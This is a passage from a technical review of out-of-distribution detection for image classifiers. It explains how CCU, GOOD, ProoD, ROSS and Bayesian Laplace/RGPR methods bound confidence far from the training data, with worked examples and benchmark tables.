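The narrow bump decays faster than the wide one, so beyond some distance the model treats every input as unfamiliar. The theorem proves that, for the full model, every class probability tends to 1/K as the distance from x to the nearest training image grows. For any tolerance ε, there is a distance beyond which no class gets more than (1 + ε)/K. This holds in every direction, whereas the ReLU theorem covers only almost every ray.

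It also gives a specific distance. In the example, confidence is guaranteed to be at most 0.11 once x reaches 3.72. The formula printed in the theorem gives 2.63, where confidence can still be 0.22, because its last term is missing a factor of √2 that the proof requires. This error doesn't affect the limit.

### Why the mixtures barely affect photographs

Meinke and Hein compared CCU with ordinary training, OE and seven other methods. These are the AUROC figures for the two CIFAR classifiers:

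| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | OE | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 96.8% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 96.5% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 91.9% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, CIFAR classes removed | 87.5% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
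| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 93.3% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 73.4% | 86.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.8% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 81.0% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, CIFAR classes removed | 80.8% | 83.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 81.6% | 80.2% |

CCU separated uniform noise perfectly. On smoothed noise, made by scrambling and blurring the pixels of test images from the familiar dataset, it beat OE by almost eight points for the CIFAR-100 classifier but did no better for the CIFAR-10 classifier. On real images it ranged from 2.4 points below OE to 0.7 above, and it was slightly below OE at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whichever was the familiar dataset. It also scored lower than OE when a digit classifier was tested on handwritten letters, at 92.0% against 95.8%. CCU improved a lot on ordinary training,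 but on real images OE achieved the same improvement without mixtures.

The arithmetic of high dimensions suggests why. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that each density had only one bump, both with the same centre, and that p_out were twice as wide. Let s be an image's typical distance from the centre per dimension, measured in widths of the narrow bump. The logarithm of p_in/p_out is then

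3072 · (ln 2 − 0.375s²).

This is about +182 at s = 1.3 and about −129 at s = 1.4, so π(x) drops from practically 1 to practically 0 between them and is effectively a threshold on distance.

Training has to put most CIFAR-10 images on the "familiar" side of the switch, since otherwise the classifier could not be confident about them. A CIFAR-100 photograph of a leopard has similar brightness, colours and smoothness to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, and a hundred bumps in pixel space can't capture much more than that. The leopard therefore ends up on the same side, π(x) is close to 1, and the output is the network's own. Uniform noise lacks the smoothness of photographs, so it is extremely far away in the rescaled distance and falls on the other side. This is only a rough account, because the real mixtures have many bumps of different widths, but it predicts the pattern in the table.

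Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), two of whom wrote the CCU paper, left CCU out of their experiments in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. They judged that earlier results had already shown that CCU adds nothing to OE unless the outliers are very far from the training data, and they give uniform noise as an example of "very far".

### CCU's bound over a whole region

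CCU has a second guarantee, which bounds the confidence for every input within a distance R of a chosen point x₀. It calculates p_in as if every familiar bump were closer to x₀ by R, and p_out as if every unfamiliar bump were farther away by R. If b is the ratio of the two results, the confidence anywhere in the region is at most

(1/K) · (1 + K·b) / (1 + b).

In the one-dimensional example with x₀ = 6, the bound is 0.103 for R = 1 and 0.70 for R = 2, although the confidence never exceeds 0.104 in the larger region. The second bound is loose because it combines the highest p_in in that region, at x = 4, with the lowest p_out, at x = 8, and no input has both.

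To test the guarantee, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise for each training set and found the largest region around each image in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K. They then searched each region for the image that made a given method most confident, with 500 steps from each of 50 starting points. In every region, for all five training sets, the search found an image that the OE classifier was more confident about than a typical real image. OE had detected unaltered noise almost perfectly, but on the images found by the search its AUROC was 0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for CIFAR-100. ACET, which runs a similar search during training, still reached 99.9% and 95.8%.

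CCU's AUROC was 100% throughout. The bound alone guarantees slightly less, because 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images also received a confidence below 0.11. If every region contained an image at its upper limit, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 would be 94.7%.

The comparison used only regions that CCU could certify, which favoured CCU. The regions are also large, and some of the images found in them look quite different from the noise at the centre, though none of the regions contained a training or test image. The experiment exposes a weakness in OE on inputs around noise, but it has little bearing on photographs.

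### GOOD: certified bounds around a photograph

A more common worry is a photograph with changes too small to see. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested CCU's guarantees when every pixel can change by at most a fixed amount ε. CCU could certify nothing useful, even around uniform noise, where its upper bound on confidence exceeded the highest confidence on any real test image.

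CCU's rescaled distance makes its regions thin in the directions in which photographs barely vary, but changing each pixel by up to ε can move an image in any direction. A region that contains all those changes has to be so large that the bound becomes worthless. Bitterwolf and colleagues blame this mismatch for the poor bounds on uniform noise and don't consider them a failure of CCU's own claim. They say that, regardless of the mismatch, CCU's bounds don't help for inputs close to the training data, such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

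Their own method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), computes the bound from the network itself by interval bound propagation. Each input pixel starts as an interval, and every layer turns the intervals it receives into new ones. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, 2a − 3b + 1) from two pixels a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, each of which may change by up to 0.01. Its value is 0.80, but it can reach 0.85 if a rises and b falls, or 0.75 if a falls and b rises.

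The method treats each unit separately, which makes it imprecise. If the next layer subtracts an identical copy of this unit, the true result is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.10 to 0.10. These errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The intervals at the output limit how much any class's logit can exceed another's. If no logit among ten classes can exceed another by more than 0.5, the confidence is at most 1 / (1 + 9·exp(−0.5)), or about 0.155. GOOD trains the network to keep these differences small around each outlier image. The confidence bound is proved separately for each image tested and holds against any attack that stays within ε.

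This leads to two versions of AUROC under attack. An actual attack gives a figure that is too optimistic, because a better attack might exist. The intervals give a figure that is too pessimistic, because no real image may reach the limit. The true worst case lies between them. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported both for a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 images, with ε = 0.01, about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels:

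| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| OE | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| CCU | 91.6% | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The guarantee makes ordinary detection much worse. When GOOD is trained for a low bound around every outlier, AUROC on unaltered images falls 14 points below that of ordinary training. The outliers, again from 80 Million Tiny Images, still included pictures of CIFAR-10's classes, and a classifier can be provably unsure about those only by being less sure about real cats and trucks. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the bound to the easiest 80% of the outliers in each batch and an ordinary penalty to the rest.

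When familiar and unfamiliar images differ in structure, the guarantee comes with little loss of performance. For a classifier of house numbers, GOOD's guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, classrooms and uniform noise, with ε = 0.03. Noise training showed the same contrast between house numbers and photographs.

When digit classifiers were shown handwritten letters, GOOD reached an AUROC of 99.0% on the unaltered images, compared with 92.7% for OE, though it had never seen a letter in training. Its mean confidence was 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for OE. Yet its guaranteed AUROC was 3.3% at ε = 0.3, a large value but the usual one for digits. A classifier can thus do well on near-OOD images without any useful certificate for them.

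### ProoD: why negative weights fix the limit

ProoD, short for Provable out-of-Distribution detector, moves GOOD's intervals out of the classifier and into the estimate of π(x). A small second network, the discriminator, computes a single number g(x), and

π(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))).

Meinke and colleagues require every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The last hidden layer consists of ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative, so g(x) is a constant minus a positively weighted sum of these outputs. If any output grows without limit, g(x) falls without limit.

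Take an input with one dimension and a last hidden layer of two units, h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, −x − 1), with

g(x) = 3 − 2h₁ − h₂.

| x | h₁ | h₂ | g(x) | π(x) | Highest possible confidence (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.758 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.106 |
| −5 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.342 |
| −10 | 0 | 9 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

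If the weight on h₁ were +2, g(5) would be 11 and the discriminator would give x = 5 a 99.998% probability of being familiar. The discriminator would then have the same ReLU overconfidence problem it is meant to prevent.

The general proof starts from the fact that a ray eventually stays in one region, where the network is affine. There, each unit in the last hidden layer equals its slope along the ray times the scaling factor, plus a constant. No slope can be negative, because the unit's output would then eventually be negative, which a ReLU does not allow. If at least one slope is positive, g tends to minus infinity, π(x) tends to zero, and every class probability tends to 1/K. This condition matters because without h₂ in the example, g would stay at 3 and π(x) at about 95% for every negative x.

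Meinke and colleagues looked for directions that break the condition. They used gradient ascent on points far from the origin to find 100 directions that kept g(x) as high as possible, but π(x) still fell to zero in all of them. They also moved away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions and tracked the confidence of several CIFAR-10 classifiers. Only GOOD and ProoD ended up undecided between the classes, and only ProoD has a proof.

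The theorem doesn't establish how far along the ray this happens, and for images the distance hardly matters because pixel values are bounded. A model can reach its limit soon after leaving its data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that its forecasts do so within a few years, but this was measured on one model, and no theorem guarantees it for ProoD.

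### ProoD: what it certifies at finite distance

ProoD's second guarantee applies to real images and doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. For a given image, interval bound propagation gives an upper bound on π when every pixel may change by up to 0.01. The formula for the highest possible confidence then turns this into a bound on the whole classifier's confidence. If π can't exceed 0.2 anywhere in that neighbourhood, a ten-class classifier's confidence can't exceed 0.28 there. The calculation works for any image, but the bound for a new outlier isn't guaranteed to be low.

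Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD's discriminator first, with a loss that uses the upper bound on g around each outlier in place of g. The discriminator requires a bound on one number, whereas GOOD requires a bound on the lead of every class over every other, which means 9,900 leads for 100 classes. When they tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%. ProoD's classifier can be an ordinary deep network because it isn't part of the interval calculation. They trained the classifier with the OE loss on the combined output while holding the discriminator fixed.

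Before that step they add a constant Δ to g(x), which is equivalent to assuming that familiar inputs are more common than the discriminator's training implied. For each dataset, they tried seven values of Δ from 0 to 6. Among the values that gave a better AUROC than OE on held-out images from the outlier collection, they chose the one with the best guarantee. If none beat OE, they chose the one with the highest AUROC.

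The CIFAR-100 classifier ended up with Δ = 5. The AUROC figures were:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | OE | ProoD | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.3% | 56.1% |
| SVHN | 81.9% | 92.3% | 91.5% | 19.7% | 61.0% |
| LSUN classrooms | 76.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 70.4% |
| Smoothed noise | 86.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 9.0% | 29.6% |

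All three classifiers had an accuracy of about 77%. On unaltered images, ProoD behaves like OE, and both do slightly worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD test. The large gains are all on far-OOD images and noise, and they come from OE.

The discriminator explains why ProoD adds nothing there. On its own, it barely separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 56.1%. On smoothed noise it does much worse than chance, usually rating the noise as more familiar than real CIFAR-100 images. The theorem guarantees that this same network will classify almost any input as unfamiliar once the input is scaled up far enough, but that evidently did not make it accurate on noise with ordinary pixel values.

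A weak discriminator does little harm because Δ mostly removes its influence. Adding 5 to g multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by e⁵, or about 148. An image's probability of being familiar then rises from 10% to 94%, and the classifier's own confidence is almost unchanged. The shift also weakens the guarantee, lowering the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 52.1% for the discriminator to 17.3% for ProoD.

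A guaranteed AUROC of 17.3% is far below chance, so an attacker could still make most CIFAR-10 images look more familiar than real CIFAR-100 images. ProoD still does better than the ordinary and OE classifiers, which fell to 0.4% and 0.2% under attack. Its own result under attack was 17.4%, almost equal to the guarantee, so neither a stronger attack nor a tighter proof would change the figure much. The guarantee also does not carry over to a detector with a fixed threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, ProoD might accept every attacked outlier in all four test sets. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method can do meaningfully better on that measure.

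The guarantees were stronger on easier tasks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown CIFAR-100 images, ProoD's AUROC was 89.8%, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training and 91.1% for OE, and its guaranteed AUROC was 46.1%. For a classifier trained on full-size ImageNet photographs of nine groups of animals, the guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% on pictures of flowers and 67.4% on pictures of aircraft. Flowers were harder to detect, perhaps because many insects in the training set sit on flowers.

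Changing the outliers had a larger effect on near-OOD detection than changing the architecture. The results above use OpenImages, a collection of labelled photographs, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive labels. With Tiny Images as outliers, AUROC for the CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 was 83.9% with OE and 80.5% with ProoD. Switching to OpenImages lowered these figures to 77.4% and 76.6%, which erased the gain on this harder test. The switch raised OE's result on classrooms, which was already close to perfect, from 97.4% to 100.0%.

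### Robustness without a certificate

More recent work has also tried to protect detectors against attacks without proving that the protection holds. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) propose ROSS, which needs no retraining. It adds random noise to an image many times, scores every copy with an existing detector, and records the median score and how much the scores vary. They assume that scores are stable around familiar images and erratic around unfamiliar ones, so ROSS raises the score of an image whose copies get similar scores.

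Some far-OOD images receive a low score in every copy, so rewarding stability would make them look familiar. ROSS therefore applies the bonus only if the median score is above the level that 95% of familiar images reach. Stability alone is a weak signal. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown CIFAR-100 images, it gave an AUROC of 72.7%, compared with 83.0% for the median score.

Stoica and colleagues report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier detectors under attack, including attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar, which neither GOOD nor ProoD tries to prevent. They describe the resistance as empirical, and earlier evidence of that kind has not always held up. ATOM, a 2021 method that trains on the outliers hardest for the classifier, was reported to reach nearly perfect AUROC on altered outliers. Meinke and colleagues then attacked its published CIFAR-10 model with a stronger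 search, and AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell to 14.4%, even though they used smaller pixel changes than ATOM's creators had allowed.

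## Bayesian ReLU networks and their infinite-feature extension

CCU and ProoD lower a classifier's confidence with a second component that estimates how familiar an input is. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a probability distribution over its weights, where a standard network has a single value for each weight. It averages the predictions of the many networks that are plausible under this distribution. If those networks agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere, the average is confident near the data and uncertain elsewhere.

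Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) that averaging predictions over a distribution of weights generally keeps a two-class classifier's confidence from approaching 1 along a ray. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), they described an addition that brings the confidence down to 1/K for any number of classes K.

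### Averaging over uncertain weights

Ordinary training picks the one set of weights θ that fits the training data best, usually with a penalty on large weights. Many other settings fit the data almost as well. Bayes' rule gives each setting a probability p(θ | D), where D is the training data. This is proportional to how plausible the setting was beforehand (its prior probability) times the probability that it gives to the training labels. The prediction for class k is then the average

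p(y = k | x, D) = ∫ softmax(f_θ(x))_k p(θ | D) dθ.

In an invented example, a classifier has two classes and a one-dimensional input α. Its logit is wα, and the probability of the first class is σ(wα), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). After training, the posterior over w is Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 1. About 95% of networks drawn from this posterior have a w between 2 and 6, so at α = 1 they give the first class a probability between 0.88 and 0.998.

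At α = 1,000, practically every network with a positive w gives the first class a probability near 1, and practically every network with a negative w gives it a probability near 0. The averaged confidence is therefore the share of networks with a positive w. That share is 99.997%, because zero lies four standard deviations below the mean of w, and the averaged confidence cannot exceed it however large α becomes. Averaging keeps the confidence only slightly below 1 here because nearly all the plausible networks predict the first class.

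### The Laplace approximation and the probit formula

Nobody can compute p(θ | D) exactly for a network with millions of weights. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights μ. The covariance comes from the curvature of the training loss at that point:

Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss summed over the training data, I is the identity matrix, and σ₀² is the variance of the prior, a Gaussian centred on zero. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small, whereas if the loss is flat, the prior sets the variance. In the invented classifier, H = 0.9 and σ₀² = 10 would give a variance of 1 / (0.9 + 1/10) = 1.

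This step needs no retraining, so engineers can add it to a network that already works. The version that needs the least computation covers only the last layer. It treats the earlier layers as a fixed function that turns an image into a list of features φ(x), and it puts a Gaussian only on the weights that turn those features into logits. For a two-class classifier built on ResNet-152, a large image network with 2,048 features, that means inverting one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. With more classes the matrix grows, and Kristiadi and colleagues approximated it by two smaller ones. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, the last-layer approximation took 23 seconds to fit. Classifying the test set then took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 100 to 151 seconds for versions that cover every layer.

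With Gaussian weights in the last layer, the logit of a two-class classifier is also Gaussian. Its mean is m(x) = μ·φ(x), and its variance is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). The average of σ over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but an approximation from the early 1990s comes close. It replaces σ(t) with the cumulative Gaussian curve Φ(√(π/8)·t), which has the same slope at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian is another Φ, and converting that back to σ gives the probit formula:

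p(y = 1 | x, D) ≈ σ( m(x) / √(1 + (π/8)·v(x)) ).

The formula divides the logit by a number that grows with the logit's uncertainty. This works like a temperature, except that the divisor depends on the input and can keep growing along the ray. The divisor is always positive, so the logit keeps its sign, and a two-class classifier keeps the same predictions and accuracy.

### Why the confidence stops at a constant

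Far enough along a ray, a ReLU network is affine, so its features are φ(αx) = αu + c for some fixed vectors u and c. The mean of the logit, μ·φ(αx), then grows in proportion to α. The variance φᵀΣφ contains the features twice and grows in proportion to α², so the standard deviation also grows in proportion to α. The quotient in the probit formula settles at

|μ·u| / √((π/8)·uᵀΣu).

The confidence therefore tends to a constant below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues also proved a bound on this constant that is the same for every direction:

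σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min) ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the combination of weights that the data determine best. They proved a similar bound for a Gaussian over the weights of all layers. Both theorems cover two classes only, and they found it difficult to extend the analysis to more.

Such a bound can be very close to 1, as it is with ‖μ‖ = 4 and λ_min = 1, which give 0.998. Lowering it to 0.6 with the same μ would require λ_min, the variance of the best-determined combination of weights, to be about 250. The theorems also don't guarantee that confidence declines with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that in a network without bias terms (the constants added in each layer), the confidence far along a ray approaches its limit from below. In the invented classifier, for example, confidence rises from 0.967 at α = 1 to 0.998 at α = 10.

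One way to lower the limit is to raise the prior variance σ₀², but this also lowers confidence on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the value that gave the correct labels of held-out images a high probability while keeping the classifier unsure about images of uniform noise. On a task made from the two CIFAR-10 classes hardest to tell apart, mean confidence fell from 96.3% to 76.4% on familiar test images. On noise scaled up by a factor of 100, it fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%.

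They tested classifiers with more than two classes on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. These are the mean confidences:

| Training set | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer version did best on three of the four datasets but failed completely on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the MNIST classifier's weight variances may be so small that the quotient stays large. If so, the result is compatible with the kind of bound they proved, since a confidence of 99.9% is still below 1.

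The last-layer version raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on the scaled noise from 10.9% to 100.0%, but the gains on real images were much smaller. AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4% on house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% on classrooms. The CIFAR-100 classifier gained 1.6 points on both.

### Infinitely many features and cubic variance

The quotient goes to zero only if the variance grows faster than α². Kristiadi and colleagues traced the variance's quadratic growth to the network's finite number of ReLU features. Each feature switches on at a point called its kink. Beyond the outermost kink, no more features switch on, and each active one contributes variance that grows quadratically.

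If the features max(0, x − c), each with its kink at c, have independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1, then each active feature adds (x − c)² to the variance of their weighted sum. With ten features, at c = 0, 1, …, 9, the variance is 91,285 at x = 100 and about 9.9 million at x = 1,000, roughly a hundredfold increase. With a kink at every whole number from 0 upward, the variance rises from 338,350 to about 334 million over the same range, almost a thousandfold increase, because the number of active features also grows with x.

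If the kinks move closer together while the weight variances shrink to match, the sum becomes an integral:

σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3.

Here σ² is a constant that sets the scale, unrelated to the function σ(t). In this limit the random function is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mirrored set of features covers negative x. For an input with N dimensions, Kristiadi and colleagues averaged the variance over the dimensions:

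k(x) = (σ²/3N) · Σ_i |x_i|³.

They chose an average instead of a product because a product is zero whenever one coordinate is zero, whereas with an average a single unusual coordinate still adds some variance.

Infinitely many features aren't enough on their own. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Gaussian process with the first-order arc-cosine kernel, which is also built from infinitely many ReLUs, has a variance that grows only quadratically. In the kernel's basic form, every ReLU's kink passes through the origin, so scaling up an input never activates a new feature.

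ReLU-GP residual (RGPR) adds a random function of this kind to each logit of a trained Bayesian network. The function has mean zero, so it leaves the logit's mean unchanged and only raises its variance, from v(x) to v(x) + k(x). Because of the cube, k(x) is tiny near the origin. Before averaging, a coordinate of 0.1 contributes about 0.0003σ², while a coordinate of 10 contributes 333σ². If the engineer shifts and scales the inputs so that the training data lie near the origin, those data carry almost no information about the added functions. The approximation can therefore leave the functions at their prior, with no further training.

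In practice, RGPR draws several sets of weights from the Gaussian, adds noise of variance k(x) to each set's logits, applies softmax, and averages the results.

For two classes, the numerator in the probit formula grows like α and the denominator now grows like α^1.5, so the quotient shrinks like 1/√α and the probability tends to 1/2. For K classes, every class probability tends to 1/K along the ray through any non-zero input. The proof for K classes uses the multi-class version of the probit formula and treats the logits as linear functions of the weights near their trained values.

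The invented classifier shows how slowly this can happen. Its logit is 4α and its network variance is α². Let RGPR add a variance of 0.01α³, which corresponds to σ² = 0.03:

| α | Logit | Network variance | Added variance | Confidence without RGPR | Confidence with RGPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 40 | 100 | 10 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 0.998 | 0.873 |
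| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ | 0.998 | 0.516 |

(The exact limit without RGPR is 0.99997, as above. The probit formula gives 0.998 because the logistic curve approaches 1 more slowly than the Gaussian curve.)

The added variance exceeds the network's own once α passes 100, but the confidence doesn't fall to 0.6 until α is about 25,000. If the training data lie between −1 and 1, that input is about 25,000 times as far from the origin as the farthest training example. A larger σ² would make the confidence fall at a smaller α, but it would also add variance at the training data.

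Pixel values can't grow without bound, but some other inputs can. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* applies the overconfidence theorem to a network that predicts a disease score from a brain scan and a point in time, where time is the input that grows.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested RGPR in the far region by multiplying uniform noise by 2,000. A Laplace approximation over all layers had a mean confidence of 64.5% for CIFAR-10 and 63.4% for SVHN, and RGPR reduced these to 29.9% and 27.5%. The theorem's limit is 10%, and most of the gap is probably due to averaging only ten sampled networks. When the added noise is enormous, each sampled network assigns almost all its probability to a randomly chosen class. With ten samples and ten classes, the most frequent class gets 2.75 samples on average, which gives a confidence of 27.5%. More samples would bring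 the figure closer to 10%.

The method left predictions near the data almost unchanged. In a regression test on housing data, it raised the predicted standard deviation from 0.405 to 0.407 on familiar inputs and from 823 to 2,504 on distant inputs.

### What RGPR does to images near the data

This stability is also a weakness. Kristiadi and colleagues remark that the version described so far has minimal effect on the network's uncertainty except far from the data, because the added variance grows slowly at first. A leopard photograph is no farther from the origin than a cat photograph, so it gets about the same extra variance.

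An image with ordinary pixel values can still produce unusual values inside the network, so RGPR also adds infinitely many ReLU features to the hidden layers. For each layer, it shifts and rescales the values by their mean and standard deviation on the training images, then computes the cubic variance using that layer's own constant σ². It then adds up the variances from all the layers. This takes only one extra pass through the network per prediction.

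Kristiadi and colleagues set these constants in two ways. RGPR-LL maximises the log-likelihood (LL), a measure of the probability the classifier gives to the correct labels of held-out familiar images. RGPR-OOD adds a penalty for confidence on smoothed noise, made by the same scrambling and blurring that Hein and colleagues used. The penalty has the same form as in outlier exposure, but here it adjusts only four or five constants instead of the whole network.

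They compared both versions with the last-layer Laplace approximation that they started from and with a deep ensemble. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, and its prediction is the average of their probabilities. It too is an average over plausible weights, but without a Gaussian or a theorem about its limit. The averages in the main text of the paper do not match the means of the rows in its appendix, so the table gives the appendix rows. These are the FPR@95 values:

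| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | RGPR-LL | RGPR-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 26.8% | 11.3% | 19.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 24.5% | 21.4% | 23.3% | 21.9% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 26.2% | 86.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 45.3% | 44.1% | 34.7% | 34.5% | 16.4% |
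| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 29.3% | 37.0% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 52.7% | 50.3% | 44.1% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 61.5% | 58.0% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 55.8% | 94.9% | 47.0% | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 60.8% | 59.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9% | 65.5% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 74.7% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
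| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |

RGPR helped the MNIST classifier the most. With the Laplace approximation, the classifier accepted almost every noise image as in-distribution. With RGPR it accepted none, even when Kristiadi and colleagues tuned RGPR without any noise. The noise images had ordinary pixel values, so RGPR can help at finite distance. On handwritten letters, the near-OOD test for digits, the gain was less than two points.

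When the CIFAR-10 classifier was shown CIFAR-100 images, RGPR-LL did not change FPR@95, while RGPR-OOD lowered it from 58.2% to 54.7%. AUROC got worse, falling from 88.0% with the Laplace approximation to 87.9% with RGPR-LL and 87.0% with RGPR-OOD. RGPR-OOD therefore improved near-OOD detection only as measured by FPR@95.

With the CIFAR-100 classifier, there was no gain on CIFAR-10 by either measure. RGPR-OOD was also about two points worse than its starting point on both house numbers and classrooms. Its mean over the five test sets still improved from 66.9% to 60.6%, entirely because of gains on clothing and noise.

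The tuned constants suggest why RGPR-OOD helped with Fashion-MNIST but hardly with CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, tuning on noise raised the input layer's constant from 0.0036 to 47, while the constants for the hidden layers changed by less than a factor of four. The extra variance therefore comes mainly from raw pixel values. Fashion-MNIST pictures have large black areas. Black lies about two standard deviations below the average CIFAR-10 pixel, and cubing that distance gives a large variance. CIFAR-100 photographs have nearly the same pixel statistics as CIFAR-10 photographs, so they get about the same extra variance. Kristiadi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it matches the results in the table.

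The deep ensemble had the best AUROC of these methods on both near-OOD CIFAR pairs, with 90.1% for CIFAR-100 images shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier and 80.1% for the reverse. But it was the worst on noise, accepting 86.0% of the noise images in the first case and 94.9% in the second, far more than the ordinary network. It also has no asymptotic guarantee.

### The cost in calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy on familiar images. For CIFAR-10 it was 2.8% with the last-layer Laplace approximation, 3.6% with RGPR-LL and 12.5% with RGPR-OOD, against 13.9% for the ordinary network. Tuning on noise thus cancelled most of the calibration benefit of the Bayesian treatment. RGPR-OOD was underconfident on familiar images, with a mean confidence of 85.9% and an accuracy of 94.3%, whereas the ordinary network was overconfident.

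The comparison between methods is safer to rely on than the ECE figures themselves. A standard ECE weights each group of images by its size, so a network with a mean confidence of 97.0% and an accuracy of 94.3% can't have an ECE above 8.7%. The ordinary network's figure is 13.9%, so Kristiadi and colleagues may have averaged differently.

They attribute the trade-off to the shape of the added variance. Each layer has a single constant that multiplies the variance of all images. If unfamiliar images lie close to the training data, no value of that constant can give them a high variance and the training data a low one.

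An experiment with closer outliers supports this. When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the constants on small ImageNet photographs instead of noise, ECE for CIFAR-10 rose from 12.5% to 20.3%. Average FPR@95 improved from 63.0% to 61.0% for CIFAR-100 but worsened from 24.2% to 39.5% for CIFAR-10.

They recommend RGPR-LL where calibration matters more. On the two CIFAR pairs, however, that version did not change the Laplace approximation's results, so it does not help a user who wants better near-OOD detection. On corrupted photographs, the gains over the Laplace approximation were also small.

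### Bayesian methods and near-OOD images since then

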